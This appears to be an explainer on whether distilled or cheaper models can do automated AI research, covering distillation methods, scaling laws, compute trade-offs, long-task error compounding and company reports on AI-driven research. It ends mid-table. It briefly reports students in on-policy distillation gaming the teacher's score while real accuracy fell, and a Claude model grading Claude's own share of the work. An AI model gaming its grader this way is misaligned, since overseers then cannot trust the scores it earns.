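# Can Automated AI Research Run on Distilled Models, or Does It Need the Frontier Model?

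## Distilled models and the work of AI research

AI developers use their own models to help build the next ones. At companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, models write research code, watch training runs for failures and look for bugs, and researchers give them harder tasks as the models improve. A developer has a limited number of computer chips, and a large model needs more chip time than a small one to produce the same amount of text. Distillation is one way to make a small model with much of a large one's ability. The developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, or on the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible output. If distilled models did research well enough, a developer could run far more automated researchers (running copies of a model that do AI research tasks) on the chips it already has.

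### Frontier, cheaper and distilled models

A developer's frontier model is the most capable one it has, and the public may not have access to it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent the autumn of 2026 examining Anthropic's research. Unreleased internal models were behind the company's recent acceleration, according to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Comparisons between models on sale can therefore leave out the model that a company's researchers are using.

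A cheaper model is one that costs less per token than the frontier model, whatever the reason. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that models read and write, and developers charge by the token. A model may cost less because it has fewer parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or because better engineering lets it run on less hardware. List prices are an imperfect guide to what a developer spends when it uses its own models, since it pays for chip time.

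A cheaper model counts as distilled here only if its makers or others have shown that it learned from a stronger model's outputs. Some developers, chiefly those that publish their models' parameters, explain how they trained a small model. Developers that sell access to several sizes of model under one name and keep the parameters secret rarely do. Claude Haiku is cheaper than Claude Opus, and Gemini Flash is cheaper than Gemini Pro, but the smaller model in each pair might have learned its skills from the larger one's outputs, from the same training data, from extra practice on tasks with a reward for success, or from some mix of these.

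If a small model in a closed family debugs programs much worse than its large sibling, outsiders can't tell whether distillation caused the gap, because they don't know whether the small model was distilled. If the small model keeps up, that doesn't show that distillation preserved the skill either. Direct evidence requires a documented teacher-student pair, and preferably a copy of the student trained without the teacher's outputs. Comparisons within a family can still show whether a given cheap model is good enough to run.

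### The tasks that make up AI research

"AI research" covers different kinds of work, and a cheaper model could keep up in some and fall behind in others. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, warns that there is little data on what the work consists of. It uses a simple division based on the two main research jobs at AI companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Research engineers write the code for an experiment, keep it from crashing, fix bugs, find efficiency gains and build datasets.

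*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of research judgment, draws nearly the same line, between implementation and research taste. Implementation is writing code, debugging and running experiments. Research taste is the ability to choose problems and experiments well and to draw the right conclusions from results. The work divides between them as follows.

| Task | What it involves | Skill |
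|---|---|---|
| Choosing problems | Forming hypotheses, ranking ideas, dividing computing power among projects | Research taste |
| Designing experiments | Deciding which run or comparison would settle a question | Research taste |
| Writing and debugging code | Turning the design into a working program, finding faults | Implementation |
| Running experiments | Starting runs, watching for crashes, keeping hardware busy | Implementation |
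| Interpreting results | Deciding what a result means and what to try next | Research taste |

The last row does not fit neatly into one category. Toner and colleagues treat the routine analysis of results as engineering, but count interpreting unexpected results among the scientist's tasks. Both placements are reasonable, since reading a score off a chart takes little judgment, while deciding whether a strange score is a discovery or a bug takes both engineering and scientific skill.

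The tasks also depend on one another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents, which are models that carry out programming tasks with tools over many steps. It points out that a failure at any step of the research can hold up the whole process, and that the tasks hardest to automate will take a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks. An average score over all five tasks could therefore overstate the usefulness of a cheaper model that codes very well but designs poor experiments.

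### Researchers and experiments on the same chips

A human researcher needs chips only to run experiments (experiment compute). An automated researcher also needs chips to run the model that does the thinking and proposes the experiments, and a chip used for one purpose is not available for the other.

The compute needed to run research agents is no longer trivial. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026, its median researcher by agent usage used more than $600 of model output a day at the prices outside customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human labour. OpenAI names compute as another limit on progress, one that may become tighter as other limits ease.

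Developers can also quickly move chips from one model to another. On August 7, after early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted work on Astra to more secure research environments. In the following week, the share of its analysed training workloads that involved Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, making up about 85 percent of the loss. Researchers were training and experimenting on these models, so the episode is little evidence of how well the other models would do as researchers.

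Suppose, for illustration, that a developer uses 20 percent of its research chips to run automated researchers and 80 percent for their experiments, then switches to a model that needs a fifth as many chips per researcher. It can keep using 20 percent of the chips for researchers and run five times as many, but they must all share the same experiment compute. Or it can run the same number of researchers on 4 percent of the chips and use the other 96 percent for experiments, which is a fifth more experiment compute than before.

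Weaker judgment reduces that gain. Jaffe and Sherburn measure research taste as a compute multiplier, which is the experiment compute a reference researcher needs to reach a result divided by the compute the researcher being measured needs. A model that needs 10 hours on a chip to match what an expert achieved in 20 has a multiplier of 2. If the distilled model has a multiplier of 0.7 relative to the frontier model, its 96 units of experiment compute are equivalent to about 67 of the frontier model's. That is fewer than the 80 the developer started with, so the switch slows research. The switch breaks even at a multiplier of 80/96, or about 0.83.

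In general, if researchers use a share *s* of the chips and the distilled model needs 1/*k* as many chips per researcher, switching is worthwhile when the distilled model's multiplier exceeds (1 − *s*)/(1 − *s*/*k*). When researchers use a tiny share, the distilled model has to be almost as good as the frontier model, because switching frees few chips. When they use 60 percent, with *k* still at 5, a multiplier of about 0.45 is enough. Much of the disagreement over using distilled models as researchers is therefore about the size of *s*.

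The formula probably overstates the value of extra chips, which favors the cheaper model, so the true break-even is probably higher. Jaffe and Sherburn measured their multiplier on a single chip running one experiment at a time. They warn that more chips are no substitute for more time, because a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, while a bigger cluster allows only more experiments in each round. The formula also leaves out what a developer might gain from having more researchers.

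### How far automation had come by late 2026

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside AI companies. The two main figures therefore come from companies measuring themselves.

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. OpenAI used a model to judge whether its agents had succeeded at researchers' requests, and excluded cases with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks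 that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

In the same account, OpenAI sorted the agents' output using a scheme from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The scheme has six phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. It has grown since, along with technical help and the monitoring of runs, while high-level planning remains a minimal fraction of the tokens. Token counts understate planning somewhat, because a plan takes fewer tokens than a program. But OpenAI also says that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

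Eleven days later, Anthropic reported that Claude, its family of models, "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*. "Leads" is level AL4 on another Epoch AI scale, which runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At AL3, it "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close direction. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above. None had reached AL5, at which a system would identify the problem, decide what to do about it, test a solution and put it to use with no human involved, as Mint explained in *AI's role in building AI surging*.

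The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), described how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how people and models carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level. The figure therefore relies on a Claude model's assessment of Claude's share of the work. The scale also shows only who did a task, not how well it was done or whether it improved the next model.

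METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, has since provided a limited outside check. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as the news site Infobae reported in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a great deal of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Staff polled informally on Slack estimated their own speed-up at around twelve times, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

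METR's interviews suggested that most of the gain came from AI assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions so far. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions. In a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he summed up one of them by saying that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

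Days later Anthropic changed its own verdict. Its safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) gives the two conditions: the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On November 9 Anthropic judged, with stated uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. The next day the company told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones, as Zinner reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

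On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a rule that makes the choice of model a practical question. Anthropic's researchers must wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve the abilities of later models, though safety work is exempt. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, dismisses the rule because nobody outside the company can check it. Even if Anthropic follows the rule strictly, the effect on its research depends on how much worse that research goes on the models it can still use.

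### Three possible answers

Cheaper models may be enough. Most of what agents produce at OpenAI is implementation work, where a program either runs or crashes and a failed attempt costs little to repeat, so many cheap attempts could beat a few expensive ones. Cheaper models would not be enough if they broke down on long tasks, where an early mistake can spoil hours of later work, or if they needed so much human help that the savings disappeared.

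The opposite view is that automated AI research needs the frontier model. If compute for experiments is the scarce input, one badly chosen training run can waste more than a distilled model's cheaper tokens save. Toner and colleagues found that frontier companies use their own best models to build better ones, but this is weaker evidence for the view than it seems. As long as people supervise most agents, their time costs more than the tokens, so a researcher will sensibly pick the best model available whatever its tokens cost. Token costs would matter more to a company running thousands of unsupervised copies.

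A mixture may work best, with the frontier model choosing, designing and interpreting experiments while cheaper models write the code and monitor the runs. This requires a clean enough split between judgment and implementation. Jaffe and Sherburn split the work this way in their benchmark, with one model proposing experiments and another coding them, and found no sign that it held back the first model's judgment compared with letting a single agent do everything. However, their coder was Claude Opus 4.8, a strong model, so a cheap one might not have worked as well.

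## How distillation works and what determines the loss

Pairing frontier planners with cheaper distilled workers makes sense only if the workers keep enough skill to do their tasks. How much they keep depends on their size, what they learned from the teacher, and the distillation method.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and picks one. Ordinary training uses real text and raises the probability the model gives to whichever token came next. In the classic form of distillation, the student learns to reproduce all of the teacher's probabilities at each position.

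The loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If *q(v)* is the teacher's probability for token *v* and *p(v)* is the student's, then

KL(*q*‖*p*) = Σ *q(v)* · log( *q(v)* / *p(v)* )

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The result is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows as they diverge. Suppose that at some point in a program the teacher gives "return" 0.7, "raise" 0.2 and "print" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.7 log(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.2), or about 0.085. A real program would tell the student only that "return" came next. The teacher's probabilities add that "raise" was twice as plausible as "print".

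Developers often combine the distillation loss with the ordinary loss. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) weights the ordinary loss by 1 − α and the distillation loss by α, and finds that a mixture generally beats learning from the teacher alone. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a study by Apple researchers, finds no significant difference between the two approaches. Both approaches require the teacher's probabilities, which usually only the company that owns the teacher has.

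### Learning from the teacher's written reasoning

The developer can also have the teacher write solutions and train the student on the text. The loss then measures how little probability the student assigned to each token the teacher wrote. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* points out that text sampled from the teacher is an unbiased sample of its probabilities, so this method has the same goal as matching those probabilities directly. Because the method needs only text, developers behind the frontier can use it on a rival's model.

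The best-known example dates from January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes long chains of reasoning before it answers. R1 learned to do this through reinforcement learning (RL), which reinforces a model's successful attempts at tasks. DeepSeek then trained smaller existing models on R1's written reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists four students built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and one built on Meta's Llama 3.1. The Qwen students learned from about 800,000 samples.

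*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) gives percentage scores for all five on MATH (competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and AIME (a harder mathematics exam).

| Student (parameters) | MATH | GPQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 81.8 | 40.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 88.2 | 51.5 | 36.7 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 85.6 | 51.0 | 53.3 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 90.4 | 55.8 | 58.6 |
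| Qwen, 32 billion | 91.4 | 59.6 | 83.3 |

Going from 32 billion parameters to 1.5 billion lowers the score by about 10 points on MATH and 43 on AIME. The AIME scores are based on about thirty problems, and the 7-billion model trails the 1.5-billion model by one problem, which is too small a gap to be meaningful. The difference between the top and bottom of the AIME column is 13 problems.

The amount of teacher text also mattered, though the effect was again less visible on the easier test. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned from a small, carefully chosen set of long solutions scored 87.0 on MATH, not far below the R1 student of the same size. On AIME it scored 36.7, less than half as much.

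DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could match a distilled one through RL alone. The 32-billion-parameter R1 student scored 72.6 on the 2024 AIME, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by RL without a teacher scored 47.0, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the economical way to make small models good, but that advancing beyond human intelligence may still take stronger base models and more RL.

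The R1 students could still improve without getting larger, though. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 55.5 on the 2024 AIME. Skywork-OR1 raised this to 69.8 with further RL training, about the same as the R1 student with twice as many parameters.

### The student writes and the teacher grades

A student trained on the teacher's text sees only the situations the teacher gets into. If it makes a mistake the teacher never makes, it reaches a situation it never trained on, and further mistakes become more likely. Thinking Machines Lab compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice has to play. Longer tasks give the student more chances to make such a mistake.

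On-policy distillation trains the student on its own writing instead:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and, at each position, gives the probability that it would have written the same token.
3. Each token gets a score, the log of the teacher's probability minus the log of the student's.
4. Training makes high-scoring tokens more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

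On average, the score is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, KL(*p*‖*q*), which is the earlier formula with the student and teacher swapped. The forward version gives a large loss when the student neglects anything the teacher might write, while the reverse version does so when the student writes something the teacher would not. With the reverse version, a small student can therefore settle on one good approach instead of covering them all. But a student cannot get a grade for a token it never writes, so developers usually train it on some of the teacher's text first.

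One of the lab's examples is a trick question about how many ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan. The student treated it as arithmetic and gave a wrong number. The teacher's penalties fell mostly on the tokens that began the wrong line of thought. The final answer got almost no penalty, since it followed predictably from what came before. The feedback from RL would have been only that the answer was wrong.

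The extra feedback saves computing power. Thinking Machines Lab cites figures from the Qwen3 technical report in which a small model scored 55.0 on the 2024 AIME after learning from teacher text. RL raised the score to 67.6 using 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 using 1,800. The lab, which sells a model-training service, reached 70 with its own 8-billion-parameter student and estimated that this took a ninth to a thirtieth of the compute needed to train on more teacher text. The estimate relies on an extrapolation of how much more text the student would have needed.

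The lab also calls the reverse KL "unhackable", meaning that a student can score well only by doing what the teacher would approve of. *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on how much protection this gives. In its mathematics experiments, some students' accuracy peaked and then fell while the score the teacher gave them kept rising. Long answers cause a related problem, because student and teacher drift further apart as the text goes on. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* reports that giving less weight to later tokens that had drifted far from the teacher improved results on the 2025 AIME by 6.9 points.

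### Learning from an agent's records

An agent's work record alternates between what the model wrote, such as commands and code edits, and what came back, such as test results and error messages. Developers can distill from these records with either of the previous two methods. The student should learn to act, not to predict what a tool will print, so *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) lets the student and teacher read the tool outputs but excludes those outputs from the loss.

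Imitation is riskier for agents than for mathematics answers because one wrong command can change the files the agent is working on and leave the student with an error message that appears nowhere in the teacher's records. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that agent distillation should cover failed attempts, execution logs, recovery from errors and the student's own runs. Developers often keep only the teacher's correct solutions for training, which removes many examples of failed attempts and what to do next.

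### Teachers the same size as the student

Several leading models of 2026 went through distillation without getting smaller. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, attributes this to the way earlier skills fade when a developer trains one model with RL on one kind of task after another. Many developers now copy a single base model several times, train each copy as a specialist in one field, such as mathematics, code or agent work, and then merge the specialists' skills into one student by on-policy distillation. The specialist in each prompt's field scores the student's answer.

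The article's examples are DeepSeek-V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which had more than ten specialist teachers. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists of 250 billion parameters each, with only one loaded on the chips at a time. *Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes merging two, one for agent work and one for helpfulness and safety. The coding company Cursor uses no separate teacher for its Composer 2.5. Instead, the model reads a hint about how to behave, and the same model without the hint learns to match the hinted model's output.

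Liang and colleagues measured how much of specialists' gains such a merger keeps. They trained six specialists from one Qwen-based model, which the specialists beat by an average of 3.6 points in their own fields. Fine-tuning the original model on the specialists' correct answers recovered 10.7 percent of that gain. Averaging the models' parameters recovered 24.1 percent, and the best earlier on-policy method recovered 79.8 percent.

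The new recipe recovered 97.0 percent. It starts from the averaged parameters, trains on questions that a specialist can answer and the original model can't, weights every specialist equally, and uses a frozen copy of the starting point to keep the student from losing abilities it already had. The task was difficult because the specialists had diverged far from the original model. For general reasoning, only 69 percent of the specialist's top 32 tokens were also in the original model's top 32.

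Performance was most fragile on tasks that required several rounds of tool use. The original model scored 72.9 on these tasks and the specialist scored 74.6. Two common methods made the original model worse at them. Its score fell to 70.7 after fine-tuning on the specialists' correct answers, and to 69.3 after the simplest form of on-policy distillation, even though the latter improved the average across all six fields. The new recipe reached 74.3. The differences are small, and the company did not publish these tests.

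A merged model of this kind costs about as much to run as one of its teachers, so a model isn't necessarily cheaper to run than its teacher just because its technical report mentions distillation.

### Scaling laws

Busbridge and colleagues looked for a formula that predicts how good a student will be. They trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on a few billion to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They varied the student's size and training data with the teacher fixed, then varied the teacher with the student fixed. Students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, because also training them on the correct next token in the text could have confounded the results.

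Their measure of error is cross-entropy, which is low when a model gives high probability to the tokens that really come next. They found that the teacher's size and training data mattered only through the teacher's own error. The fitted relation is

*L*ₛ = *L*ₜ + *g*(*L*ₜ, *L̃*ₛ) · (*A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β)^γ

where *L*ₛ is the student's error, *L*ₜ the teacher's error, *N* the student's number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens it learned from. *L̃*ₛ is the error the same student would have reached through ordinary training, and *A*, *B*, α, β and γ are fitted constants. The factor *g* is

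*g* = *L*ₜ^(−c₀) · (1 + (*L*ₜ / (d₁*L̃*ₛ))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

with four more fitted constants. A student of unlimited size and data would end up with its teacher's error. For a real student, a better teacher has two opposing effects. It lowers the first term, *L*ₜ, but raises *g*, because a very good teacher is harder to imitate. Past a certain point, improving the teacher makes the student worse, which researchers call the capacity gap. The formula predicted students' errors to within about 1 percent.

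The law also shows when distillation is worth doing. If a teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training up to a certain amount of data, which is larger for larger students. With enough data, ordinary training always catches up. If a developer has to train a teacher just to make one student, training the student directly is better. A company with a frontier model is better placed because it already has a teacher it can use for many students, but it still has to run the teacher on every token each student learns from.

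*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that these laws cover pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses a large body of ordinary text. Reasoning and agent skills come mostly from later stages.

Later work supports the capacity gap but suggests that the teacher's error may not be all that matters. Lu and Liu trained 24 teachers of different sizes on different amounts of data and used each one to train a student of 1.7 billion parameters. With teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the student's accuracy on 15 benchmarks improved by 4.3 percent when the teacher was the student's own size, but by only 2.8 percent when it was nearly five times larger. Even a teacher identical to the student except for its random initial weights improved accuracy by 1.5 percent. The gains are small, and Lu and Liu chose the best mixture of losses separately for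 each kind of test, which probably inflates them all slightly.

Bao and colleagues moved the question to on-policy distillation. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics with RL and used each one to teach students of every size, 25 combinations in all. If *G* is the student's best accuracy and *G*ₜ the teacher's, their fitted law is

1 − *G* = 0.97 · *N*ₛ^(−0.30) · *N*ₜ^(0.27) · (1 − *G*ₜ)^(0.95)

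with the student's size *N*ₛ and the teacher's size *N*ₜ in billions of parameters. The student's error is nearly proportional to the teacher's error, and at equal accuracy the smaller teacher is the better one. Bao and colleagues tested that surprising prediction on a 7-billion student. A 1.5-billion teacher with 63.6 percent accuracy brought it to 77.5 percent, while a 3-billion teacher with 66.0 percent, taken a tenth of the way through its own RL training, brought it to only 73.8.

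The law treats any teacher larger than the student as if it were the student's size, because larger teachers brought no further gains. The smallest student reached 40.8 percent with a 3-billion-parameter teacher and 37.7 percent with a 14-billion-parameter one. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) reports a similar limit, with a 1.7-billion-parameter student learning about as much from a 4-billion-parameter teacher as from a 14-billion-parameter one. If this holds at larger scales, a developer that wants a small research model gains little by using its best model as the teacher. But all these models are tiny by frontier standards, and Bao and colleagues ran each combination only once.

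Their results also bear on DeepSeek's claim that small models do better by learning from a stronger one. At every size, students that learned from a teacher of their own size scored within half a point of RL alone, and larger teachers added little or nothing. By contrast, in the Qwen3 results, on-policy distillation beat RL by almost 7 points on a harder exam. The disagreement matters for automated research. If distillation only reduces the compute that RL needs, a small model can never learn more from the frontier model than it could by practising. If it adds something, each new frontier model could improve smaller models beyond what they could reach alone.

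### Equal scores and unequal ability

All of these results rely on benchmark scores. In an April 2026 position paper, Wang objects to how researchers use them. Papers on distillation usually show that a student matches its teacher on some main score and conclude that it also matches on the other abilities that matter in use. Wang calls this the retention assumption. A matching score doesn't guarantee it, because training and testing compare the two models on only a few measurable features, and they can differ freely on the rest.

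Wang lists finding bugs, writing tests, choosing tools and recovering from failed attempts among the abilities that coding agents may lose in distillation. An agent needs these when a task goes wrong, and a benchmark that counts solved tasks measures them only indirectly. For a model that does research, research taste would belong on the same list.

The reasoning is hard to dispute, but it applies to any two models with similar scores. How much it matters depends on how often the hidden differences are large, and Wang reports no new experiments. The clearest numbers come from MetaCompress, a test of distilled code models that Wang cites. It changes a program in ways that should not affect the answer, then checks whether student and teacher still behave alike. They behaved differently in up to 62 percent of cases, and ordinary accuracy scores had missed these differences. Under deliberate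 attacks, the students' performance fell by up to 285 percent more than their teachers'. Both figures are the worst results found, and these code models do much narrower work than research agents.

Wang accepts that a student can usefully differ from its teacher, for instance by dropping a bad habit, and that nobody can measure every ability. Wang proposes only that developers state which abilities matter for the intended use, test them on hard cases, and report what the student lost.

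### Size, distillation and precision

A cheaper model may be worse than the frontier model because it is smaller, because distillation failed to pass on a skill, or because the developer stored its parameters less precisely to save memory. Better training can fix a failure of distillation but not a limit caused by the model's size.

Model size alone has a large effect. When Lu and Liu trained models on the same 50 billion tokens without a teacher, average accuracy on 15 benchmarks rose from 38.1 percent at 0.7 billion parameters to 43.5 percent at 8 billion. The gap was much wider on the mathematics problems that Bao and colleagues used. After the same kind of RL, the 0.5-billion-parameter model solved 39.8 percent of them, the 1.5-billion model 63.6 percent, and the 3-billion model 73.6 percent.

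To isolate the effect of distillation, the student and teacher must be the same size. In Bao and colleagues' experiments, such students matched RL almost exactly, and Liang and colleagues' merged model averaged 73.6 against the specialists' 73.7. These results suggest that a well-run distillation loses little by itself, and that a small student falls short mostly because of its size. But the scores are on the kinds of task the models were trained for, so Wang's objection fully applies.

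Lowering the precision of a model's weights can degrade some abilities more than others. In *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) restricted each weight in the main layers of a Qwen model with about 0.8 billion parameters to one of three values. On the ten benchmarks where the compressed model still clearly beat guessing, it kept an average of 77 percent of the original's score, ranging from 89 percent on a reading test to 55 percent on sorting news by topic. This average overstates the compressed model's overall performance because it excludes 17 other tests on which the model did not clearly beat guessing.

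Compression damaged specialist knowledge most. The researchers trained a simple classifier to read answers to exam questions from the model's internal state. It was right 43.8 percent of the time with the original model and 26.2 percent with the compressed one, where chance is 25 percent. The compressed model seems to have lost the knowledge, because the classifier would have found more of it if the model merely had trouble expressing it. After further training on judging whether film reviews were positive, however, the compressed model reached 96 percent of the score of an original that had the same training. The study comes from a company that makes such models. It retrained the compressed model on only 72 million tokens, so some of the damage may be repairable. Three-valued weights are also far coarser than the 8-bit and 4-bit formats that developers commonly use to run models, so those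 formats probably do less damage.

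## Long tasks and debugging in cheaper models

Research engineering involves long chains of commands, so a difference between models that is too small to show up on a short benchmark can become large just because the task is long.

### How small differences compound

If a task has *n* steps, the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the task, the chance of success is *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets 99.5 percent of steps right completes a 20-step task 90 percent of the time, and one that gets 99 percent right completes it 82 percent of the time. A benchmark of 100 such tasks could easily be too small to detect that difference. Over 200 steps, the two agents succeed 37 percent and 13 percent of the time.

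The same formula gives the longest task an agent can handle at a chosen success rate. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarking the Residual* that success falls below a threshold *s* after about log(*s*)/log(*p*) steps. With *s* at 50 percent, that is 139 steps for the better agent and 69 for the other, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. This step count resembles a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

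A lower price makes up for a higher error rate only on shorter tasks. If an automatic check shows whether an attempt worked, a developer can rerun the cheaper model until it succeeds. The expected cost of a success is then the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. At 200 steps, the cheaper model needs 2.7 times as many attempts, so at a fifth of the price it still costs less per success. But the price ratio is fixed, while the ratio of attempts needed grows with every step. At about 320 steps, the cheaper model needs five times as many attempts, which cancels the savings.

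### Recovery, clustering and inherited errors

Peng and colleagues treat *p*ⁿ as a baseline. It assumes that every step is equally hard, that failures are independent and that agents never recover from a mistake.

The gap between the two agents narrows greatly if they can recover from errors. Suppose the 200-step task has a reliable test after every 20 steps, and the agent can redo any block that fails. The better agent then needs about 11.1 blocks of work on average to finish the ten, and the weaker one needs 12.2. The weaker agent does about a tenth more work, instead of making 2.7 times as many attempts at the whole task. A cheaper model's prospects on long tasks therefore depend heavily on how often its work can be checked before the end.

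Failures also cluster in certain tasks. Suppose an agent gets 99.9 percent of steps right on half of its tasks and 98 percent on the other half, an average of 98.95 percent. If every step had that average success rate, the agent would complete 12 percent of 200-step tasks. It actually completes 42 percent, because it finishes about 82 percent of the easier half. Rerunning it on the harder half helps little, since it fails those tasks almost every time.

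Errors can also make later steps harder, which the formula leaves out. Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, a benchmark of 100 chains of bugs in real software projects. Agents fixed 58.9 percent of bugs when they started each bug from correct code, and 36.5 percent when they had to build on their own earlier changes. In 318 of 663 later failures, the same system had solved the bug from correct code. A model that makes more mistakes presumably also faces harder later steps, because it has to work with more of its own bad code.

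Peng and colleagues propose separating these effects by testing an agent on each stage from a clean start, multiplying the success rates, and comparing the product with its success rate on the whole task. An agent that makes each of four repairs 80 percent of the time should complete all four 41 percent of the time. If it completes all four only 10 percent of the time, compounding alone can't explain the result. Running this test on a frontier model and a cheaper one would show whether the cheaper model only makes more mistakes or also handles their consequences less well.

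### Larger and smaller models on longer tasks

Models with equal scores on short tasks can score very differently on long ones, even when both models are expensive. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) compares scores on SWE-bench Verified, where the agent fixes one reported problem in existing software, and NL2Repo, where it writes a whole project from a description. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 score 96.2 and 96.0 on the short benchmark but 56.8 and 75.3 on the long one. A cheaper model can also beat a more expensive one on long tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), matches GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified and beats it on NL2Repo by 48.9 to 45.1.

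Many benchmarks that claim to test long work don't. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) examined 734 tasks that agents do by typing commands into a terminal. They distinguish a task's work, the number of operations it requires, from its depth, the number of turns that must happen in sequence because each depends on the previous turn's output. They estimated depth by telling agents their turn limit and finding the smallest limit at which any agent succeeded. Of the computer-generated tasks that agents could solve, 94 percent took three turns or fewer. An agent can pass many of them with one long script, without reading an error message.

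Huang and colleagues then built 105 deeper tasks of three to six segments. Each segment contains a step where the usual approach fails and only running the commands reveals why, so the tasks test debugging directly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 47 percent, GPT-6.1 Sol 44 percent, and GPT-6 Luna, from OpenAI's cheaper line, 20 percent. Luna is also one version older than Sol, so size may not explain the whole gap between them.

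Sonnet 5.5, the best model, passed an average of 88 percent of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash, the worst, passed 74 percent. These rates compound to a 47 percent chance of passing six segments in a row for Sonnet and 16 percent for GLM. At these rates, Sonnet has better than even odds of finishing five segments in a row, while GLM has better than even odds of finishing only two.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a cheap open-weight model, passed 40 percent of the tasks, only 4 points behind GPT-6.1 Sol. It took 46 turns per run, compared with Sol's 32, and its runs lasted more than twice as long. A typical run still lasted under 15 minutes, so the tasks take many turns but are far shorter than a day's research.

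*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) allows a comparison within two model families. The exam has five levels, and every model's pass rate falls from the first to the fifth. A full run took these models 16 to 33 hours.

| Model | Level 1 (%) | Level 5 (%) | All levels (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.2 | 20.0 | 42.2 | $411 |
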